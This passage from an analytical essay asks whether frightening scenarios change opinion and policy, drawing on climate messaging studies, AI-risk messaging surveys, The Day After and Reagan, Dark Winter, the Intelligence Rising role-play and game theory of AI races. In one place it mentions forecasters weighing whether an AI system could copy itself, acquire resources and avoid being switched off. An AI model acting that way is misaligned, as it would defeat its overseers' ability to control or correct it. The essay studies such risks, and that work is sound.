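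| Outcome | Exercise with the largest effect | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Reducing psychological distance | 2.3 points higher out of 100 |
| Support for climate policies | Letter to a future generation | 2.6 points higher out of 100 |
| Willingness to share a post | Negative emotion | 12.1% more sharing |
| Trees planted | None | No exercise raised planting, and several lowered it |

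All three pictures of a bad future lowered tree planting. The gloomy text was the best way to get people to share a post, which takes almost no effort, but it made them less willing to do tedious work for the same cause. This is partly because the exercises that reduced planting were also the longest and left participants with less patience for the task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five exercises raised planting, but these three did not. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that vivid consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile, as Witte's theory would predict. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

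The gloomy text also failed with the people campaigners most need to persuade. Average belief in climate change was already 85.7 out of 100, but the text reduced support for climate policies among participants with low to moderate belief. The letter raised support across nearly the whole range of belief. The exercise that raised belief the most used disasters that had already happened, such as hurricanes Harvey and Irma for Americans, so visible harm accounted for some of that increase.

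In every group, people who supported climate policies more strongly also planted more trees. But the letter raised support and lowered effort, so this correlation probably reflects the kind of people who support climate policies. A campaign that strengthens belief may therefore not increase effort, even when the two are correlated.

Another exercise is relevant to Harris's third step, from private belief to common knowledge. Participants guessed how many of their compatriots considered climate change a global emergency, then learned the true figure, which was 65% in the United States. The exercise had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share. However, it did not create common knowledge, because participants did not learn that the others had also been told the figure. Laboratory games in which groups can lose everything together come closer to the situation Harris describes.

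The failure on tree planting may not apply to all behaviour. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later tournament of the same kind, found some strategies more effective than others, although feedback on people's own carbon footprints did not change their behaviour. Experts struggle to predict what will work. When academics tried to predict the American results of the 63-country experiment, they did no better on behaviour than simple rules such as assuming no effect.

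### Messages about AI

Stories can widen the range of harms people think of. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms participants named into 17 types. In the control group, almost four fifths of the answers concerned damage to health, loss of a service or breaches of privacy. People who read and discussed a story also named political and cultural harms, and violence. The variety of answers, measured by Shannon entropy, was 2.3 in the control group and 3.7 in the discussion group, which is roughly the difference between answers spread evenly over five types and over 13. But a wider range of worries can make agreement harder, as Kwan feared.

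Critics of catastrophic stories worry instead that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

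The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and it stayed higher than concern about catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten, a possible sign of distraction. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear again in the third experiment, which was the largest.

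These results count against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not settle whether institutions get distracted, because regulators and funders must divide limited staff and money. Critics also blame talk of extinction for increasing hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and the faster development that followed alarmed people.

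People can become more worried about a technology without wanting to hold it back. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition and about AI policy, but the main text of their article gives no results for either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked about action more directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18. From each set, participants picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

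A ranking of this kind shows only which messages people prefer. The study had no control group and observed no action, so it can't show whether any of the messages, whatever its rank, would change people's opinions or lead them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilise the public on AI, and were looking for a message to do it with. Their focus groups give a reason to doubt that the top-ranked message would work, because people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even if worries about jobs and children did lead to political action, voters might demand retraining schemes and safer chatbots rather than a halt to more powerful systems.

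Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak effect of messages about existential risk partly to terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. That explanation is doubtful, since Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory and confirmed none. People may instead find extinction improbable, as polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. Their data on web searches also suggest that visible harm moves people more than foresight does. Americans and others had heard warnings of extinction for years, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides connected with chatbots. They even attribute the influence of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, to its audience's familiarity with pictures of Hiroshima.

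*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for restraint directly, with separate scales for slowing AI down and for banning some of it. The second scale included a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both kinds of limit. This fits Harris's second step, but it is a correlation, like the one between policy support and tree planting. It doesn't show that a message that made people see more risk would also increase their support for a ban.

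### How far arguments move newcomers and experts

People who are new to the subject can change their minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard University in March 2026, before and after a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The share who called the risk a global priority was already 93% before the discussion and rose to 96%. The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, and without a control group the survey can't show how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from the mood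 of the evening.

Informed people who argued at greater length changed their opinions much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The worried group were experts on the subject, and the sceptical group were mainly "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in predicting world events. They exchanged arguments and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each median changed by about a fifth, and the worried group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

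The groups did not expect events to resolve their disagreement soon either. One of their best questions was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between them, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point. Their forecasts were closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

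The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and people with firm views are hard to persuade, so others might have converged further. Still, the result counts against the expectation that clear argument will produce a shared belief. It does less damage to the case for restraint. A 0.12% chance is about one in 830, and under Jonas's rule that nobody may gamble with the whole of humanity, even a sceptic could want to hold back. The two groups would then have to agree on what risk is acceptable, and exchanging forecasts does not settle that.

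### Whether the effects last and reach policy

Most of these studies measured opinions within minutes or hours. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, about four fifths of the samples had outcomes measured on the same day, and only 27 had outcomes measured more than two weeks later. The effects in those 27 were no smaller on average, but they come from different studies with different messages, so they do not show that any one effect lasted. To show that, researchers would have to question the same people again after weeks or months. In that time, people would also hear from companies and politicians who want the technology, whereas in most experiments nobody argues against the warning.

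Even a lasting change of opinion may not change policy. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Yet in various polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. When many people worry about an issue but few put it first, officials and organised interests largely decide policy, according to political research cited in the paper.

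Climate policy can have strong public support without matching action. In the 63-country experiment, average support for the nine policies was already 72 out of 100. Vlasceanu and colleagues concluded from this, and from the small effects of their exercises, that top-down change might need to take priority over trying to change public opinion.

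## How films, exercises and role-play change official decisions

A picture of a bad future might change policy without convincing the public, if it reaches the right official. Campaigners' favourite example is *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. President Ronald Reagan found it deeply depressing, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of missiles. Harris and his co-host Aza Raskin told the story this way on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in March 2026, where they wanted "a Day After for AI" and hoped that *The AI Doc* would be one.

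### The Day After and its audience

The film follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear war and the radiation sickness afterwards. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, puts the audience at about 100 million, more than half of American adults. The film-makers called it apolitical, and none of its characters takes a position on nuclear weapons. But the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". Nuclear freeze campaigners and conservatives both expected the film to change people's minds about policy. The campaigners, who wanted both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties and sent out discussion guides. Conservatives feared that the film would panic Americans into disarming.

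A national telephone study found no sign that the film *The Day After* changed public opinion. Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports 510 interviews on the evening of the broadcast before the film began and 418 after it ended. Interviewers asked about defense spending, the freeze, disarmament, the likelihood and severity of nuclear war, and whether people thought they could do anything about it. Support for a mutual freeze and opposition to unilateral disarmament did not change. Samples of this size could have missed a small shift. If support for a mutual freeze was around 77%, as other polls found, a change of less than about five points would have been hard to tell from chance.

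One answer did change, in Reagan's favour. Before the broadcast, nearly 47% of people declined to name either Reagan or the Democrat Walter Mondale as more likely to preside over a nuclear war; afterwards, 58% did. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. That is a strong term for a greater reluctance to link the president with nuclear war. George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC straight after the film to defend the administration's policy, so some people interviewed later may have been responding to him.

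Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked about more than policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, believed they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to survive it. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war, yet were more likely to say they intended to act. Under Witte's theory of fear messages, people who feel less able to act should instead turn away from the danger. However, it is easier to state an intention than to act on it, and many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak thought the publicity and controversy around the film had contributed.

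Another of the main studies, Feldman and Sigelman (1985), found that the film made people more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and rebuilding the country. Less educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry more about nuclear war. Policy preferences did not change, either in this study or in more than a dozen others cited in Fiske's 1986 review, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, including a survey of 435 Boston-area residents by Cross and Saxe (1984), in *The Day After*. The extra attention to nuclear war faded within several weeks.

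Fiske offers several reasons. Most people already supported a mutual freeze, so support had little room to grow, and the film recommended no policy. She also argues that thinking more about an issue usually strengthens a person's existing reaction. Overpeck describes two families who watched the film with a television news programme. The Levys, who supported deterrence, thought it was propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it was a jolt to complacent people. Both families saw the same message in the film, but they still disagreed about whether it was right.

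Some people called a toll-free number and contacted antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. Fiske reports that the White House did not receive a flood of calls, whereas Overpeck writes that its switchboard needed a day to count them all. Neither found a surge of support for the nuclear freeze.

Polls over a longer period suggest that a real event worried people more than the film did. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, collected answers to a question that pollsters repeated in the same words. In June 1983, 51% of respondents said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. In late September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, the figure was 59%. In early December, after the film and a widely publicised scientific warning that nuclear war could darken and freeze the Earth, it was 60%. The attack on the airliner was a visible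 harm, although people also took it as a sign of a much greater one to come. Worry may already have been so common by September that the film could add little. Even in December, 52% in another poll named an economic problem as the country's main concern, while 18% named nuclear war.

These surveys count against the idea that the film changed policy by changing public opinion. They leave open whether it changed the president.

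### What Reagan wrote about the film

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October, almost six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He could not say whether it would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was that the United States had "to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

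Retellings often leave out Reagan's mention of a deterrent. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Raskin quoted Reagan as writing that "we have to do" all "we can to see that we never have nuclear war". The omission makes the sentence sound like a turn towards disarmament, when Reagan was restating his existing policy of preventing war by being strong enough to retaliate.

Reagan's next comment on the film was less friendly. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called it "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and recorded a plan for Shultz to "take it over" on ABC by saying it showed why the administration must keep doing what it was doing. Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* bases the claim in its title on the two entries. That goes a little too far, because a president can be shaken by a film and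 still want to stop his opponents from using it, though neither entry records a change of mind.

Raskin also said that the film had changed Reagan's thinking about whether a nuclear war could be won, and cited Reagan's memoir. Overpeck gives a similar account of the memoir. But Reagan had already said publicly in April 1982, eighteen months before he saw the film, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He may have said this to calm protesters, since his administration was then trying hard to win over people who feared its nuclear policy.

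Powell finds little effect on the public but thinks the effect on Reagan was massive. He cites a telegram in which Reagan supposedly told Meyer that the film had played a part in the agreement with the Soviet Union. This is poor evidence, because Powell takes it from a later book, and Meyer said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth.

Reagan's reaction looks much like those Fiske found in ordinary viewers. He already dreaded nuclear war and believed in military strength, and on 10 October he wrote about both with more feeling than usual. The film could still have mattered if it made one of those convictions more urgent at the right moment. To show that it did, a historian would need to find a decision that Reagan would otherwise have made differently or later.

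### What else could explain the change in policy

People usually point to Reagan's speech of 16 January 1984 as that decision. In it he told the Soviet Union, which he had called an "evil empire" ten months earlier, that the two countries had a common interest in avoiding war and reducing arms. The speech came eight weeks after the broadcast, but several other things had also happened in those weeks or shortly before them.

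| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option", the removal of all intermediate-range missiles from Europe |
| April 1982 | Reagan says that a nuclear war cannot be won |
| June 1982 | Hundreds of thousands of people march in New York against nuclear weapons |
| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 |
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
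| Early November 1983 | NATO holds Able Archer, an exercise that alarms the Soviet military |
| 18 November 1983 | Reagan attends a briefing on the American nuclear war plan |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives his conciliatory speech |
| February 1987 | Mikhail Gorbachev drops his demand to link a missile treaty to limits on missile defense |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |

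The case that the film influenced Reagan is strongest if it was one of several shocks. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan changed course because of events in the autumn of 1983, including the film, the war-plan briefing and Able Archer. The media scholar David Craig gives the film more credit in his book, subtitled "How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War", which he discusses in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023). Craig argues that a drama could reach people who would never have watched a news programme about the arms race. That explains the size of the audience, but the surveys give no reason to think that viewers then pushed Reagan towards a treaty.

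The evidence that the briefing influenced Reagan is at least as strong as the evidence that the film did. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience" in the same diary entry in which he dismissed the film as propaganda. He had also asked for it himself, as the military chiefs had been working for two years on a plan he requested in October 1981. By asking in his first year as president what would happen in a nuclear war, Reagan showed that he already took the possibility seriously. The historian Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan had wanted to get rid of these weapons long before he became president.

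That diary entry also contains the clearest hint of the later change in tone. After talking with Shultz about opening new channels to Moscow, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to reassure them, without being soft, that nobody intended to attack them. He did not connect this thought with the film or mention Able Archer, an exercise that had ended only a week before. Some Soviet officers may have mistaken the exercise for cover for a real attack, but historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

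In his memoir, Reagan also gives an important role to the shooting down of the Korean airliner, which led him to foresee a greater harm. He reasoned that if a Soviet pilot had simply mistaken an airliner for a military plane, a Soviet officer at a nuclear button could make a far worse mistake, and so the world needed arms control.

Some evidence suggests that the decision to negotiate came before most of these shocks. The historian Lawrence Wittner, writing in Boston Review, drew on his interviews with several of the officials involved. Jack Matlock, who wrote the January speech, recalled that when he joined the White House staff some months earlier, colleagues told him that the president had "decided it's time to negotiate with the Soviets". Other policies did not change. Reagan went ahead with deploying new missiles in Western Europe a few days after the broadcast, and more than a year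 passed before the two countries returned to arms talks. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

Wittner credits the antinuclear movement and never mentions the film. He argues that the protests limited what the administration could do. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that Reagan wanted, and even for those it required a serious effort at arms control in return. West European governments, afraid of their own voters, told Washington that they could not accept American missiles without real negotiations. In 1984 Reagan's campaign strategists considered public fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability". Gorbachev told his colleagues in February 1987 that dropping the link with missile defense would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Reagan could hardly refuse, because he had been offering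 to remove these missiles since 1981.

Others think American strength produced the treaty. On this view, the Soviet Union gave up its missiles because the United States had deployed its own and could outspend it. George Bush said in 1992 that the administration had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and had won peace through strength, and Wittner attributes the same view to the historian John Lewis Gaddis. Gorbachev and two senior colleagues denied that American military power had intimidated them, though both they and Bush had obvious reasons to favor their own accounts.

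Foresight played a part even without the film. Many of the protesters in New York and Bonn were trying to prevent a war that had not happened, and the war-plan briefing was itself a scenario. The treaty is therefore better evidence for the influence of foresight in general than for that of any one film. The evidence is still mixed, because the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown everyone what the weapons did, and because the protests worked partly by threatening politicians with the loss of votes and money. The treaty also owes a great deal to Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 through events in which the film's American viewers had no part.

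### Scenarios that led officials to prepare

A film that Reagan saw four months earlier is more clearly linked to a decision. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new games accidentally dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the film's influence in *Dark Territory* (2016). Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. A few days later, at a meeting with advisers and members of Congress, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

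The question led to a series of official studies. In September 1984, fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the first presidential directive on computer security. It gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting American computers. Congress thought this gave a spy agency too much power over civilian systems, and it reduced the agency's role in 1987.

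Specialists already knew about the danger. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that computers shared over a network could not keep secrets safely. The screenwriters of *WarGames* asked him whether their plot was plausible. Through the film, a sixteen-year-old forecast reached Reagan, who could make the government look into it. The evidence for the film's influence is much stronger than for that of *The Day After*, because Reagan asked a specific question, a named official answered it and a document followed.

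None of this held back the technology. The film ends with the computer working out that nobody can win a nuclear war and that the best move is not to play. Reagan's government responded to the part about hackers, but it did not disconnect its weapons from computers or build fewer weapons. Officials could improve computer security on their own authority, whereas acting on the film's larger lesson would have required an agreement with Moscow.

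Biological weapons offer a similar case. In June 2001, several American research institutes ran an exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. Former senior officials played the National Security Council during a smallpox attack on three states. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and David Gergen played his national security adviser. As Reagan's communications director in 1983, Gergen had complained that *The Day After* would leave many people feeling hopeless. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine and soon had to decide who would get them. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) reports that after less than two weeks of simulated time, 16,000 people in 25 states had smallpox and 1,000 had died, and the players learned that the disease could kill a million. The organisers had assumed that each patient would at first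 infect ten others, which critics thought much too high compared with past outbreaks.

By the end of 2001, the United States had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The Dark Winter exercise probably helped, since its organisers briefed members of Congress and Vice President Dick Cheney on it that autumn. But the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, the year before the exercise. The attacks of 11 September 2001 followed the exercise, and letters containing anthrax killed five people within weeks. Without those attacks, the exercise might have led only to a report and a few speeches. It also failed to persuade most of the health workers who were supposed to be vaccinated. In 2002 the government hoped to protect about half a million of them, but only about 40,000 accepted.

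Again, officials prepared for an attack but did little to restrain the technology behind it. In July 2001, a month after Dark Winter, the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put American secrets at risk. There is no sign that the exercise changed anyone's view of the inspections. A vaccine stockpile protects a country whether or not its rivals cooperate, which makes it an easier choice than a treaty for a frightened government.

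Exercises can also fail to prepare a government. From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals and companies. In the scenario, tourists bring a new strain of influenza from China to Chicago, 110 million Americans fall ill, and 586,000 die. According to a draft report that the New York Times published in March 2020, the players did not know which agency was in charge, states were unsure how to ask for equipment, the government lacked money for a response, and American factories could not make enough masks and medicines. The same problems recurred when Covid-19 reached the United States a few months after the exercise.

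Officials had less than half a year between the exercise's final stage and the first reports from Wuhan, too little time to build mask factories, so the unrepaired weaknesses do not show that they ignored the exercise. The failure to act on earlier exercises and reports, which had described many of the same weaknesses, is harder to excuse. The repairs needed money from Congress and agreement among agencies with other priorities. The predictions were good and the officials who ran the exercise believed them, but those officials did not control most of what had to change.

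Cases like these also come from a biased sample. People remember Crimson Contagion because a pandemic followed it, and *WarGames* because a presidential directive followed it. Governments run many exercises that don't change any decision and aren't followed by a crisis, and few people write about them. The famous cases are therefore evidence that a scenario can influence a decision, but not of how often this happens.

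### Exercises in which researchers record the results

Researchers who run the same exercise many times can avoid part of this problem. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the organisation Climate Interactive developed World Climate, a role-play of climate negotiations. Players represent countries or groups of countries and pledge to cut emissions. A computer model then shows how much the world would warm under their pledges. The first pledges usually fall well short of the target, so the players negotiate again.

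Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed more than 2,000 participants in 39 sessions in eight countries, before and after the role-play. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt it was more urgent, and intended to do more about it. Americans who opposed government regulation changed as much as the others. Larger gains in urgency went with larger gains in intention to act, but larger gains in knowledge did not. This fits poorly with Harris's view that clarity leads to action if clarity means understanding the facts, but fits better if clarity includes feeling how serious they are.

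All of these results are participants' own reports. People who have just spent an afternoon working on climate change in a game with friends will probably say that they intend to do more, but the tree-planting results of Vlasceanu and colleagues are a reason to doubt such statements. The study also had no control group. The pledges in the game are decisions of a sort, but the players face no consequences for them, so a student who plays China can promise to close its coal plants without any miners losing their jobs.

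Experiments in "future design", a research programme led by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, test how people decide when money is at stake. In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had groups of three people take turns, with each group representing a generation. Each group chose between an option that paid its own members more and one that left more for the next group. In some groups, one member had to speak for future generations. Of these groups, 60% chose the option that was better for later groups, compared with 28% of the others.

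This is better evidence than a survey because people gave up real money. It also resembles what Jonas wanted when he complained that people who do not yet exist have no lobby. Having someone speak for future people seems to help, at least among Japanese students in a laboratory. Saijo and his colleagues have also tried the method with real policy in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan. Some residents took part in planning discussions as if they were living in 2060, and they gave more weight to long-term problems than residents who spoke for the present. These discussions are a weaker test than the laboratory work, since residents who are told to speak for the future can be expected to do so.

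However, neither setting includes a rival. In the laboratory, a group that held back lost only some money. It did not have to fear that another group in the same generation would take the larger payment and use the money against it. The experiment shows that people can be brought to care more about those who come after them, but a company or government that holds back on AI also has to think about its current competitors.

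Researchers connected with the University of Cambridge designed Intelligence Rising, a role-play in which rival teams act as governments and leading AI companies over several simulated years. They choose which technologies to develop and how much to spend on safety, and they can negotiate, spy on one another or make threats. The players know from the start that very advanced AI could be catastrophic if its developers have not made it safe.

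Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Knowing about the danger did not stop teams from racing. Races repeatedly destabilised the simulated world, and good outcomes generally required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Players often made international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game, which fits the pattern of restraint after visible harm.

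These observations of what players did are better evidence than what players said about themselves afterwards. But they come from the memories of facilitators, who did not run a version in which players knew nothing of the danger, so there is no way to tell whether the warning made teams race less than they otherwise would have. Players also know that they will go home at the end whatever happens, and some may race because it makes a better game. The largest difficulty is that the designers decided how much a team gains by getting ahead and how likely an unsafe system is to cause a disaster. If those choices make racing the best strategy, sensible players will race, but a real government with different incentives might not.

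## When shared fear makes holding back the rational choice

A company or government convinced of a danger still has to decide what to do about rivals that may not stop. Harris thinks common knowledge of the danger is enough to make holding back rational. Game theorists can work out when that is true, and experimenters have tested it on groups who stood to lose money together.

### Two developers and a risk of disaster

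Suppose two companies are developing the same technology. If both hold back, each gains 3. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gains 4 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gains 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains more by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), although both would prefer that both hold back than that both race.

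Now suppose that whenever at least one company races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each company 10. Each company then loses 10*p* on average, even if only one of them races.

| A company's payoff | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 − 10*p* |
| It races | 4 − 10*p* | 1 − 10*p* |

If *p* is above 0.1, a company whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, since 3 is then more than 4 − 10*p*. The danger has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. But a company whose rival races still does better by racing, however large *p* is, because the rival has already created the danger and racing at least earns the company 1 to set against the expected loss. When *p* is 0.3, each company gets 3 if both hold back and −2 if both race, but a company that stops while its rival races does even worse.

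A company's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, it does better by holding back when *p* times *q* is more than 0.1. A company that puts the risk of disaster at 20% needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back, while one that puts the risk at 50% needs to be only more than 20% sure. The more a company fears disaster, the less trust it needs, but it always needs some.

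One doubter is enough to make both companies race. Suppose the first company believes *p* is 0.05 and the second believes it is 0.3. The first expects 3.5 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it will race whatever the second does. The second knows this and expects −3 from holding back and −2 from racing, so it races as well. Even the doubter then expects only 0.5, when it could have had 3. Common knowledge of what each believes doesn't help them, because the worried company then knows that its rival will race.

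Common knowledge does help if both companies believe *p* is 0.3 but each thinks the other believes it is 0.05. Each then races because it expects the other to. If they learn each other's real estimate, they can both hold back, although they still have to trust each other to do it. Harris's argument works for these companies, which resemble the worried relatives in his story.

The figure of 10 for the disaster's harm is arbitrary, and a worse disaster would make mutual restraint stable at a lower risk. If the harm were 1,000, any risk above 0.1% would be enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the disaster with the value of winning. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make holding back the best response to a rival who holds back. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. A reader objected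 that someone who expects superhuman AI to save him from ageing and death may value winning enormously. The author replied that few government officials think this way, but that the heads of AI companies might.

### What happened when groups knew the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, gave a related problem to 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, without telling them it was about the climate. The students played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, and could buy up to ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player in the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every player lost about €15. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would go home in debt.

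Before buying chips, each player proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to keep to them. Half of the groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. The other half knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. Within each half, some groups knew the loss would be €15, and others knew only that it would be between €10 and €20.

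Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two failures, a single player had bought far fewer chips than pledged. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the catastrophe. The other four had at least an 80% chance of it, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun. Groups bought just over 150 chips on average when they knew the threshold and fewer than 80 when they did not. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

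The prices explain the result. When the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth can reach it by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. These cost her €6 and pay her back €0.75, so she spends a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15. If the others buy nothing, she cannot reach 150 alone, so she does best to buy nothing too. This makes it a coordination game, and the players' pledges helped them settle on the obvious solution of 15 chips each.

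When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single chip is sure to decide the outcome. The cheap chips bring the group only to 100. After that, each expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for her €1, while the group gets €2. Each player gains by not buying expensive chips but wants the others to buy them, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If all ten players had bought all their chips, each would have gone home with €30. If nobody had bought any, each would have had about €16.

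These results count heavily against Harris's inference. In all 40 groups, the players saw one another's pledges and knew that everyone had read the same instructions. They knew that the catastrophe would hurt everyone and that together they could prevent it, but they did so only when the danger also gave each player a selfish reason to contribute.

### How much uncertainty is too much

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) next looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They kept the same chips and prices, fixed the loss at €15 and reported on 500 students. The possible thresholds always centred on 150 chips, but the width of the range varied. In a narrower range, each chip does more to lower the chance of catastrophe. If the range is ten chips wide, an expensive chip saves its buyer €1.50 on average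 and returns €1.55 in all. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip returns €0.80, which is less than it cost. The return equals the cost at a width of 15.8 chips, so a selfish player should contribute only when the range is narrower than that.

| Possible thresholds | What an expensive chip returns to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
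| 150 exactly | Up to €15.05, if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

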